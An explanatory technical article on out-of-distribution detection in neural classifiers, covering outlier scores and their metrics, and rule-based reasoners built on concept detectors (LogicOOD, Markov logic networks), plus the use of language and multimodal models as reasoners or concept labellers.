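# Using language models as reasoners for out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

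## What out-of-distribution detection is and where a reasoner fits in

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Neural classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, such as photographs of road signs labelled by name. The process that produced those examples (certain cameras, certain roads, one country's signs) defines the training distribution. Inputs like the training examples are in-distribution (ID), while inputs that the process would rarely or never produce are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection identifies OOD inputs while the classifier is running, so that a person or a fallback system can take over before anyone acts on a bad label.

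*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier) defines OOD inputs as all $x$ with $p_{\text{data}}(x) < \alpha$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution behind the training data and $\alpha$ is a cut-off. Nobody can compute $p_{\text{data}}$ for real photographs, so researchers take a second dataset with other classes and treat it as OOD. The difficulty of the test depends on the dataset they choose. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs do not. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from text. If the training classes are banking requests about transfers, a question about an account balance is near-OOD. If the training task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence, a question about the first American in space is far-OOD.

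A classifier can be confidently wrong on either kind, partly because of how it computes its confidence. The last layer of the network outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one over the known classes and leaves none for "none of these". The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, logits of 1 and 3 give the leading class a probability of 88%, and logits of 1 and 6 give it 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Kirchheim and colleagues show an outlier image that their traffic-sign classifier labelled "Priority Road" with 100%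 confidence.

### Scores and how to grade them

Most detectors consist of an outlier score $D(x)$, which is higher the more an input looks OOD, and a threshold $\tau$. The system rejects any input that scores $\tau$ or more. The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It takes the classifier's top probability and flips the sign:

$$D(x) = -\max_y \frac{\exp f(x)_y}{\sum_i \exp f(x)_i}$$

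Here $f(x)_y$ is the logit for class $y$. Logit-based scores use the largest unnormalised logit, or a smoothed version of it called the energy score. Feature-based scores use the network's internal representation of the input. For example, the Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to each class's features and measures how far a new input's features lie from the nearest Gaussian. Ensemble scores average the probabilities of several networks, so disagreement among them lowers the top probability.

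Researchers usually evaluate an outlier score with two metrics, both of which can be calculated by hand for ten images. Suppose a road-sign classifier receives five ID and five OOD images. The outlier score is MSP plus 1, which keeps the values positive without changing their order.

| Images | Outlier scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 |
| Five OOD | 0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 |

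The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Five OOD and five ID images make 25 pairs. The OOD image at 0.05 scores higher than two ID images and ties with a third, which gives 2.5. The one at 0.30 scores higher than four, which adds 4. The other three each score higher than all five, which adds 15. The total is 21.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.86, where random guessing would get 0.5.

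The FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Catching four of the five OOD images is only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.05 to catch all five. The detector then also rejects the ID images at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, which makes the FPR95 60%. Catching the fifth OOD image accounts for two of these three false rejections, since a threshold of 0.30 would catch the other four and reject only one ID image.

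Some papers swap the roles of ID and OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, then measure the share of OOD inputs that also pass. For the ten images, the same scores give an FPR95 of 40% under this definition, so FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

On real images, no score is best in every setting. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers shared one architecture and differed only in training. More accurate classifiers were not reliably better detectors. The average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the ordinary training recipe, and then fell slightly. Detectors still do poorly on hard test sets. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation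 images, the lowest FPR95 that any pairing of classifier and score reached was 64.4%. But some of the apparent failure on older benchmarks comes from dirty test sets. On 11 of these, restricting the test to cleaned subsamples cut the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to a feature-based or logit-based score will turn it into the probability that an input came from a different distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate them, so if an airplane happens to trigger one of those features, the network may label it with high confidence. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those in the training data, while logit-based scores measure how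 unsure the network is about which ID label to assign.

A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached about 95% accuracy on those classes and was then tested on dogs. Training had not required it to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped almost completely in its feature space. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Uncertainty about the label can also make an ID image look OOD. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the network is rightly unsure of the label even though the images are ID. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

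In a more telling test, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. A real detector would never have those OOD examples to train on, yet even with them the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. They treat the remaining error as a limit that no feature-based score can beat, though the limit is approximate because a non-linear classifier might do somewhat better. On their hard near-OOD test, the error stayed above 5% even for a very large vision network pretrained on internet-scale data.

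Adding a class for "anything else" helps a classifier detect OOD inputs only when those inputs resemble the examples in that class. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

Defenders of classifier scores can reply that a misleading probability may still rank inputs well. In the experiment where noise received 91% confidence on average, MSP separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to score even higher. Class labels can also help. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that training with ID labels improves detection under certain conditions. With the image collection CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels added 12.3 AUROC points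 on near-OOD inputs and 6.06 on far-OOD inputs. The gain was larger on near-OOD inputs, where the objection is strongest, but it shows only that labels help, since a detector can improve substantially and still confuse cats with dogs.

Another reply is that a strong enough form of the objection would rule out every detector. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a no-free-lunch theorem showing that for any detector and any fixed ID distribution, there is some OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing, since one can always place the OOD inputs where the detector accepts them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) suggests that methods may work in practice because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case. This reply is fair against a demand for perfection, but it is weaker against the dog example, which nobody had to construct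 with a particular detector in mind.

The strongest reply is that a detector should target wrong predictions, whatever their cause, because those are what an operator usually wants to catch. Uncertainty about the label is close to the right quantity for that purpose. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues for judging monitors by whether they discard incorrect predictions. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that elaborate detectors do about as well as MSP or worse under this kind of evaluation. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for evaluating the detection of misclassifications and out-of-distribution inputs together. But a confidence score will miss a dog that the network confidently labels a cat, whichever target is used.

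Some reported failures come from mistakes in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, to a document benchmark whose supposedly OOD class, memos, had been in the training data. With memos removed from training, the same detector scored 0.911. But the gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after this correction. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier with access to OOD labels scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted on ID data alone closed that gap.

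### Concept detectors, state and reasoner

If a classifier's training leaves out the knowledge needed to recognize an odd input, one can try to supply that knowledge from another source. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, use the example of a blue stop sign. Most people would immediately recognize it as out of place because they know that stop signs are red, but this knowledge is difficult to build into a score computed from logits or features.

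The alternative uses concept detectors, separate networks that each output one human-readable property of the image, such as its class, colour or shape. Together, these outputs form the state, here "stop sign, blue, octagon". A reasoner then checks whether the state is valid, meaning that it breaks no rule in a knowledge base. If one rule is "a stop sign is a red octagon", the state is invalid and the system rejects the image, however high the class probability was. The broken rule also explains the rejection, which an outlier score alone cannot do.

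The wrong-question argument still partly applies to this design. The concept detectors are usually classifiers trained on ID data themselves, and a colour network must output one of its colours whatever the image contains. However, the design accepts an input only if the detectors' outputs are consistent with one another. An OOD input sometimes meets this condition, so a valid state does not prove that the input is ID. The blue stop sign is arguably still a stop sign. If it is, rejecting it is right when the aim is to flag rare inputs but wrong when the aim is to discard incorrect labels.

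A yes-or-no verdict also produces odd results under the usual metrics because it gives only two possible scores. Suppose a reasoner rejects four of the five OOD images in the earlier example and one of the five ID images. Of the 25 pairs, 16 are wins, 8 are ties and 1 is a loss, giving a respectable AUROC of 0.80. But catching the fifth OOD image requires rejecting every image, so the FPR95 is 100%. LogicOOD, the detector that Kirchheim and colleagues built on this design, therefore uses a conventional outlier score whenever the state is valid.

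### Three uses of language models

The reasoner in LogicOOD is a solver, a program that draws conclusions from formal rules by fixed, checkable steps. It can apply only the rules people give it. A language model can take its place, receiving the state in words and returning a judgement on whether the properties fit together. Nobody then has to write down that stop signs are red, because the model's training text covers that and much else. But the language model doesn't follow fixed steps, so there is no guarantee that the same state always gets the same verdict for the same reason. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) found that researchers were already prompting language models for verdicts on anomalies such as unusual log entries, but had not yet widely done so for OOD inputs.

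Much of the work that pairs language models with OOD detection uses them for something other than reasoning. One use is to supply knowledge in advance, by describing the ID classes or naming OOD classes that might appear. A separate model that matches images to text then does the scoring. The language model doesn't judge individual inputs, but its errors still affect the scores. *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Dai, Lang and colleagues, reports that using such descriptions indiscriminately does catastrophic damage to detection because some of them are hallucinated.

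The other use is to measure the language model's internal features, as with any other network. Liu and colleagues took LLaMA models without further training and scored sentences by the distance between their internal representations and those of ID sentences. On far-OOD text, the AUROC was about 0.99 at every model size. On near-OOD banking requests, it was 0.89 for the smallest model and 0.96 for the largest. *AP-OOD* (2026) also uses distances between internal representations to flag OOD text, in tasks such as summarisation. Such methods can detect OOD text very well, but they belong to the feature-based family because they don't prompt the model with a question or give a reason for a rejection that a person could check.

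## Choosing the concepts and training their detectors

A property is useful to a reasoner if a network can detect it in an image and existing knowledge limits which values each class can have. The age of a traffic sign fails the second condition, because signs of every class grow old. Colour and shape meet both, since traffic regulations fix them for every sign. The label "stop sign" also implies "red" and "octagon", so Kirchheim and colleagues could train LogicOOD's colour and shape detectors without annotating more images.

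The smaller the share of possible states that are valid, the more the knowledge constrains the detectors. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contains photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Class, colour and shape can form 1,720 states, of which only 43 are valid, one for each kind of sign. If the detectors answered at random on an OOD image, with every state equally likely, they would produce a valid state 2.5% of the time. Another test of LogicOOD used 16 kinds of primate and took its concepts from a hierarchy of word meanings, in which a gibbon is a lesser ape and a lesser ape is an ape. Each state has eight variables, the class and seven yes-or-no properties, and 16 of the 2,048 possible states are valid.

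Faces are harder to work with. Kirchheim and Ortmeier also used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as grey hair and heavy make-up. No class label implies these attributes, so each needs its own annotation, and the annotations contain many errors. The rules relating the attributes also have exceptions, since most grey-haired people are not young but some are.

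When concept labels are derived from the class, a detector may learn to recognise the class instead of the concept. Every stop sign in the training set is labelled "red", so a colour network could label them all correctly by recognising stop signs, without learning anything about red. It would then also label a blue stop sign "red". This is an inference from how the labels are assigned, not a measured effect, but recolouring a few photographs would be an easy way to test for it.

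Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, propose two measures of how well a set of concepts suits an OOD detector. Their concepts are directions in a network's feature space that an algorithm finds, not properties that a person names in advance. To measure detection completeness, they rebuild the network's features from the concept scores alone, run the detector on the rebuilt features and compare its AUROC with the original:

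$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

A detector that drops from 0.90 to 0.80 has a completeness of 0.75. Concept separability measures how far apart the concept scores of accepted and rejected inputs are, relative to the spread within each group. Concepts learned to explain a classifier did not carry over directly to explaining its OOD detector. Named properties probably call for the same caution, because a property that separates the known classes well is of little use if OOD inputs show the same values in the same combinations.

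### How errors add up

Each added concept brings another chance of error. If eight detectors are each right 95% of the time and err independently, all eight are right on $0.95^8$, or about 66%, of inputs. With three detectors the figure is 86%. Kirchheim and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that the detectors report for an input $x$, and $z$ the true state. Let $\phi'(x)$ and $z'$ be the same with one more concept. Then

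$$p(\phi'(x) = z' \mid x) \le p(\phi(x) = z \mid x)$$

Adding a detector cannot raise the probability that the whole state is right, because the longer state is right only when both the shorter state and the new detector are right. Whether the detectors' errors are independent affects only how fast this probability falls. If the eight detectors always erred on the same inputs, the whole state would still be right 95% of the time.

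A detector error can produce a wrong state that is still valid. For example, keep-left and keep-right signs are both blue circles, so a class detector that confuses them breaks no rule. But if the colour detector mistakes a stop sign's red for blue, the state becomes invalid. The 34% of inputs with at least one error is therefore an upper bound on false rejections, as long as the true state of every ID input is valid.

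In the primate test, the class detector mislabelled 46.8% of the ID images that the rules rejected, compared with 18.6% of ID images overall. The rules about apes and monkeys are true of every primate in the set, so each of these rejections must come from a detector error. The class detector was right on the other 53.2% of rejected images, so at least one of the seven yes-or-no detectors must have been wrong on each of them.

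Kirchheim and colleagues argue that adding concepts and rules makes a system "increasingly unusable but not increasingly unsafe", because an addition can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. This holds for the system's verdicts, but operators may start to ignore a system that rejects a third of ordinary inputs. Better networks ease the problem. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier changed the kind of network behind their traffic-sign detectors, the AUROC of rule checking with weighted rules ranged from 0.82 for a small network to 0.90 for a vision transformer, although the transformer also received larger images.

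### Separate networks or a shared encoder

LogicOOD uses a separate network for each concept because its designers suspected that a shared network would make correlated errors. Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested this on the German traffic signs. They trained a single encoder, which turns an image into features, with three linear classifiers on top for class, colour and shape. The table gives the AUROC for both designs. The ensemble averages the three detectors' outlier scores and uses no rules.

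| Method | Separate networks | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.862 | 0.477 |
| Ensemble alone | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Rules with ensemble | 0.999 | 0.570 |
| Weighted rules with ensemble | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Rule checking can detect an OOD image only if the detectors' outputs contradict each other. If a photograph of a wall happens to produce features like those of a priority-road sign, which is a yellow square, three linear classifiers that share those features will tend to output "priority road", "yellow" and "square". These outputs satisfy the rules, so the wall is not flagged as OOD. Separate networks learn different features, so they are less likely to all make matching errors on the wall.

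When a detector only accepts or rejects each input, its AUROC equals one half plus half the difference between the share of OOD inputs it rejects and the share of ID inputs it rejects. The rules therefore rejected OOD images about 72 percentage points more often than ID images with separate networks, but about 5 points less often with the shared encoder.

Correlated errors probably explain only part of this drop. The ensemble alone ranked over 99% of pairs correctly, so the rules could pull the combined AUROC down to 0.570 only by giving ID images the top outlier score. The published averages imply that the rules rejected between 42% and 60% of ID images, compared with at most 0.5% when the networks were separate. The share of OOD images rejected fell from about 72% to between 38% and 55%, as expected if correlation hid contradictions. But correlation should also have reduced contradictions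 on ID images, and these increased. The shared classifiers were therefore probably less accurate as well as more alike, and the fall from 0.86 to 0.48 likely overstates the harm from correlation alone.

### Asking one model for every property

A multimodal model can name an object's class, colour and shape without training on the task. So can an open-vocabulary model, which looks for whatever a text describes. Adding a concept then means adding a phrase to a prompt. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared concept labels from three such models with reference annotations. On photographs of birds, Grounding DINO, which locates objects from a description, reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On celebrity faces, the best model was the multimodal LLaVA, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67.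 On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, LLaVA's precision and recall were both only 0.13.

Debole and colleagues suspect that the generated pictures were themselves OOD for these models, since the training data surely included colours and simple shapes. If so, this is a problem for an OOD detector, which depends on its concept detectors most when the input is strange. These models were small by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

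A classifier can predict the correct class even when the concepts behind it are wrong. One classifier that learned its concepts from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, predicted the final label on the generated pictures with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96. Its concepts had an average AUROC of 0.31, compared with 0.99 for concepts learned from the reference annotations. The concept scores contained information about the label but did not measure the properties they were named after, so each concept detector needs to be tested against labels for its own property.

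Multimodal models also tend to report the property an object usually has, even when the image shows something different. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models on altered pictures, such as a three-legged chicken or a four-striped Adidas logo. The models counted correctly 17% of the time, and about 76% of their answers matched the usual count. The problem has lessened but not gone away. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on objects with an unusual number of parts. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the bias seems to start when the model recognises the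 object in the image.

Colour is a safer concept to use. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured everyday objects and asked three models what colour "this" object was. All three scored above 80%, and their mistakes were mostly between close hues such as gold and orange, which is a reason to keep a colour vocabulary coarse. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, asked five models a similar question and found that recolouring lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 points.

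However, the wording of the question matters a great deal. When Lietzow and colleagues showed the models the recoloured image but asked what colour such an object usually is, accuracy fell from over 90% to between 18% and 56%, because the models often named the colour in the image. A designer who wants a model's general knowledge should therefore ask for it without showing the image, as happens when a reasoner receives only a description of the state in words.

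The shared-encoder result may also apply to multimodal models, though this is an inference. These models also answer every question from one representation of the image. If a model recognises a stop sign and reports eight sides because stop signs usually have eight, without counting them, it hides the contradiction that the reasoner needs. But the shared traffic-sign encoder was trained on data in which the class always determined the colour, while multimodal models are trained on images of red and blue things in many shapes. The results on recoloured objects suggest that this variety helps, so the risk is probably greater for counts of parts than for colours.

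Hiding the rest of the object might make the answers more independent, but the measured gains are modest. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, and accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models crops and enlarged views of the altered region. These views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for several open models or made them worse. The test was harsh, because the prompts deliberately reminded the models of what is usually true of the object. Separate networks are still safer where class labels supply the training data, and a multimodal model makes more sense where nobody has labels for the property.

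### Telling a detector's error from a reasoner's error

When a system gives the wrong verdict, a person can look at the image, correct the state and run the reasoner again. If the verdict is then right, a concept detector was at fault. If it is still wrong, the fault is in the reasoner, its knowledge or the choice of concepts. Checking some correct verdicts the same way is also useful, because a detector's error and a reasoner's error can cancel out.

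In one case, LogicOOD rejected a partly hidden ID sign. The class detector had labelled it "keep right" with 96% confidence, while the other detectors correctly identified a yellow square. Correcting the class makes the state valid, so the class detector caused the rejection and the reasoner applied its rules correctly.

Errors on OOD images are harder to diagnose because the images may have no correct class. LogicOOD accepted one as a keep-left sign after its detectors detected a blue circle, which is a fair description of the picture. An extra detector, trained on example outliers to tell signs from everything else, had also wrongly classified the image as a sign, and correcting that error would have led to a rejection. Without this detector, no correction to colour or shape would help, and the system would need another concept.

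### Plausibility checks for object detectors

Object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a scene and name them, sometimes report a pedestrian where there is none. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues check each box with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then computes the class from those alone. The system crops the image to the box and removes its colour. One network then scores ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. A second, small network computes a class from the scores, and the system raises an alarm if that class differs from the object detector's label.

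This design has no written rules because the second network learns which parts go with which object. It also tolerates some errors in the concepts. The five detectors for parts of people were each right 90% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would be right on only about 66% of images, yet the model identified people with 87% accuracy. The colour filter makes the model far more robust to bad weather. In simulated fog, accuracy on people was 85% with the filter and 35% without it. But a checker with this filter could never detect a blue stop sign.

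When used to flag detection errors, the checker missed most of them until Keser and colleagues adapted it. On one collection of everyday photographs, it flagged only 4% of the apparent false detections of people. They inspected more than 50 of the misses and found that most reflected missing or inaccurate labels in the test data. They then fine-tuned the checker on examples of the object detector's mistakes in driving scenes. The share of false pedestrian detections that it caught rose from 1% to 95%, while the share of alarms that were correct fell from 83% to 72%. For cars, the share of false detections caught rose from 7% to 56%. Partly hidden objects remain a problem, because a box containing half a person may be misplaced or may correctly mark someone half hidden behind a tree.

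## Writing the rules by hand or learning them from data

In LogicOOD's knowledge base for traffic signs, every rule has the same form. The class of a sign implies its colour and its shape:

$$\text{class}(x) = \text{stop sign} \rightarrow \text{colour}(x) = \text{red} \wedge \text{shape}(x) = \text{octagon}$$

The arrow means "if ... then" and $\wedge$ means "and". A state breaks this rule only if its class is "stop sign" and its colour or shape is wrong. Kirchheim and colleagues gave each of the 43 kinds of sign a rule like this.

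The reasoner is a program in Prolog, a language for logical facts and rules. It takes the concept detectors' outputs as facts and checks whether they satisfy every rule. The rules are expressed in first-order logic, but no procedure can decide in every case whether one statement in full first-order logic follows from others. Prolog restricts rules to Horn clauses, in which any number of conditions lead to at most one conclusion. The stop-sign rule becomes two Horn clauses, one for the colour and one for the shape. "Nothing is both an ape and a monkey" is also a Horn clause, but "every ape is a lesser ape or a great ape" is not, because it has two possible conclusions. The time needed to check one state against a set of Horn clauses grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

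The simplest detector based on this check has a yes/no score:

$$D_{\text{rules}}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \phi(x) \in S \\ \tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the set of valid states, while $\phi(x)$ is again the reported state and $\tau$ the rejection threshold. This score treats all valid states alike, even when the detectors were barely confident in their answers. LogicOOD therefore replaces the zero with a weighted sum of the concept detectors' own outlier scores:

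$$D_{\text{LogicOOD}}(x) = \begin{cases} \sum_i \lambda_i D_i(x) & \text{if } \phi(x) \in S \\ \tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each $D_i$ is the MSP score of one concept detector, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. If the class network gives "stop sign" a probability of only 60%, the outlier score rises even when the colour and shape fit. An invalid state leads to rejection, however confident the networks are. Without rules, every state would be valid and only the sum would remain, as in the ensemble. The ensemble uses the same networks as LogicOOD, so comparing their results shows how much the rules add.

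### Why a new rule never adds a valid state

A state is valid if it satisfies every rule in the knowledge base, so adding a rule can shrink the set of valid states but cannot enlarge it. Of the 1,720 states for traffic signs, 40 have the class "stop sign", and the stop-sign rule removes 39 of those. With all 43 rules in place, one state per class remains.

Wrong rules also shrink the set of valid states. If someone added "stop signs are blue" to the correct rule, no state with the class "stop sign" would be valid, so the system would reject every photograph that the class network labelled a stop sign.

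In principle, correct rules can only help. If no ID input ever has a certain state, rejecting inputs with that state excludes no ID inputs and may catch OOD inputs that a conventional score would accept. However, this holds only for the true states of inputs, and the concept detectors sometimes output wrong ones.

For a small problem, an engineer could list the valid states once and look up each new state in the list, but this soon becomes impractical. The 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA allow $2^{40}$ states, about 1.1 trillion. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that listing the valid states is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. Counting is hard even when each rule only forbids two properties from occurring together. A reasoner can avoid this problem by checking only the current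 state. A safety assessor can read the rules and look for gaps, but cannot review every state that a large knowledge base would accept.

### Signs, primates and fruit

Kirchheim and colleagues tested LogicOOD on three image collections and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table gives the AUROC, with the FPR95 in brackets.

| Method | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
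| Class network alone (MSP) | 0.9904 (2.5%) | 0.9495 (22.1%) | 0.9640 (18.4%) |
| Ensemble, no rules | 0.9977 (1.0%) | 0.9589 (14.1%) | 0.9819 (8.6%) |
| Rules alone | 0.8608 (100%) | 0.7390 (100%) | 0.7455 (100%) |
| LogicOOD | 0.9985 (0.6%) | 0.9219 (15.5%) | 0.9851 (7.3%) |
| LogicOOD with outlier training | 0.9994 (0.1%) | 0.9435 (10.9%) | 0.9991 (0.2%) |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.9970 (1.1%) | 0.9818 (7.7%) | 0.9986 (0.4%) |

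On traffic signs, the rules raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.9977 to 0.9985, a statistically significant gain that cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 0.23% to 0.15%. Most of the improvement over the class network came from averaging the scores of the class, colour and shape networks, which requires no rules. The OOD images were also easy to detect because they came from five sets of unrelated pictures, such as textures and everyday scenes. The experiment did not test the case that motivates the design, a real sign in the wrong colour.

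On primates, the rules lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 0.9589 to 0.9219, below that of the class network alone. The rules were correct, but errors by the concept detectors gave some ordinary photographs of primates invalid states. Each of these photographs received the highest outlier score, so it ranked at or above every OOD image.

The fruit test used only two concept detectors, one for the kind of fruit and one for its colour, with rules such as "a banana is yellow". The rules helped a little, but the Mahalanobis score, which uses no rules, did better than LogicOOD. Kirchheim and colleagues suggest replacing MSP in LogicOOD with a feature-based score.

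The version with outlier training adds the extra detector for signs (or primates, or fruit) and a rule that every input must be one. The other networks and rules did not change, which shows that the system is easy to extend. But the large gains are weak evidence that reasoning helps. On signs, the AUROC of the rules alone rose from 0.86 to 0.9992, mainly because an ordinary classifier had now seen OOD examples in training. On primates, the added rule could not restore the ID photographs that the other rules had rejected, and the AUROC stayed below the ensemble's.

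The rules also provide explanations. The class network labelled one outlier "Priority Road" with 100% confidence, but the other detectors reported a red square instead of a yellow one, so an operator can see why the label is doubtful. The explanation does not show which detector was wrong, or whether the picture shows a sign at all. Another outlier received the same label and confidence, but the detectors reported a yellow square, as the rules require, and only the network with outlier training rejected it. The explanation is then "right colour and shape, but not a sign", which does not show why that network rejected it.

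### What an AUROC of 0.86 means for a yes/no score

Suppose a detector rejects a share $c$ of OOD inputs and a share $r$ of ID inputs, and has no other scores to give. Draw one OOD input and one ID input at random. The OOD input scores higher if the detector rejects it and accepts the ID input, which happens with probability $c(1-r)$. The two tie if the detector rejects both or accepts both. Counting ties as half gives

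$$\text{AUROC} = c(1-r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[cr + (1-c)(1-r)\big] = \frac{1 + c - r}{2}$$

With traffic signs, the rules alone had an AUROC of 0.8608, so $c - r$ is about 0.72. The result of the combined detector, LogicOOD, limits how large $r$ can be. An ID image that the rules reject gets the top score, so it can at best tie with an OOD image, and the detector loses at least half a point on every pair that includes it. LogicOOD lost only 0.15% of all points, so the rules rejected at most 0.3% of ID images and caught about 72% of OOD images.

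A detector that catches 72% of OOD inputs with a false positive rate $r$ close to zero is much better than its FPR95 of 100% suggests. Because its score is only yes or no, it can reach 95% only by rejecting every input. If it caught 95% or more, its FPR95 would drop to $r$. This explains why Kirchheim and Ortmeier report an average FPR95 of 93.8% for the same kind of rule checking on other OOD images. The rules must have caught at least 95% of OOD inputs in a few of the tests behind that average.

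The AUROC is misleading in the other direction. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same formula and shows that the result depends heavily on how ties are treated. If ties count for nothing instead of half a point, the AUROC is $c(1-r)$, which would be about 0.72 for the traffic-sign rules. He also warns that the usual plot, which joins the points with straight lines, suggests a range of trade-offs that a yes/no predictor does not offer. For a reasoner that returns only a verdict, $c$ and $r$ are more informative than either metric.

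The same method gives a rough estimate for the primate test, where $c - r$ is about 0.48. The drop from the ensemble to LogicOOD implies that the rules rejected between 5% and 11% of ID photographs. The class network mislabelled 18.6% of ID photographs, so most of its mistakes must have passed the rules. The rules did not reliably catch wrong labels because some mistakes, such as confusing one monkey with another, can leave the state valid.

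The traffic-sign rules permit only one colour and shape for each class, so a language model that received the same states and judged them all correctly would return the same verdicts as Prolog, with the same AUROC of 0.86. It would also miss the remaining 28% of OOD images, because their states were valid. A language model could help more where nobody has written the rules or where the rules have exceptions.

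### Giving each rule a weight

Rules are rarely complete and correct outside fields with written regulations. Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks* (2006), asked four members of a university computer science department to write down rules about it. Their 96 rules included "students are not professors" and "each student has at most one advisor". Most were usually true but had exceptions, and the full set was contradictory. Under strict logic, no state can satisfy a contradictory set of rules, so a detector built on one would reject everything.

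A Markov logic network avoids this by attaching a number to each rule. A state that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible:

$$P(z) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i \varphi_i(z)\Big)$$

For a single image, $\varphi_i(z)$ is 1 if the state $z$ satisfies rule $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ sets how much the rule matters, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all states add up to 1. If two states differ only in whether they satisfy rule $i$, the one that does is $e^{w_i}$ times as probable. Strict logic is the limiting case in which all the weights go to infinity.

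Kirchheim and Ortmeier turned this into an OOD detector. Calculating $Z$ requires a sum over every possible state, but $Z$ is the same for all inputs and so does not affect their order. Leaving it out, along with the exponential, gives the outlier score

$$D_M(x) = -\sum_i w_i \varphi_i(x)$$

Suppose three rules have weights 5, 4 and 1. An image that satisfies all of them scores −10. Breaking only the rule with weight 1 raises the score to −9, and breaking only the rule with weight 5 raises it to −5. A high score can therefore be explained by listing the broken rules and their weights. In one case, the class network labelled an OOD image as a stop sign, but the image did not have an octagonal shape, which raised its score by about 4.89. If that were the only rule, a state satisfying it would be about 133 times as probable as one breaking it.

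After training the concept detectors, Kirchheim and Ortmeier fit the rule weights to ID data by making the states of the training images as probable as possible. Rules that ID images nearly always satisfy get higher weights than rules with many exceptions. When experts have no data, Richardson and Domingos recommend that they write down how often each rule should hold and fit the weights to those frequencies.

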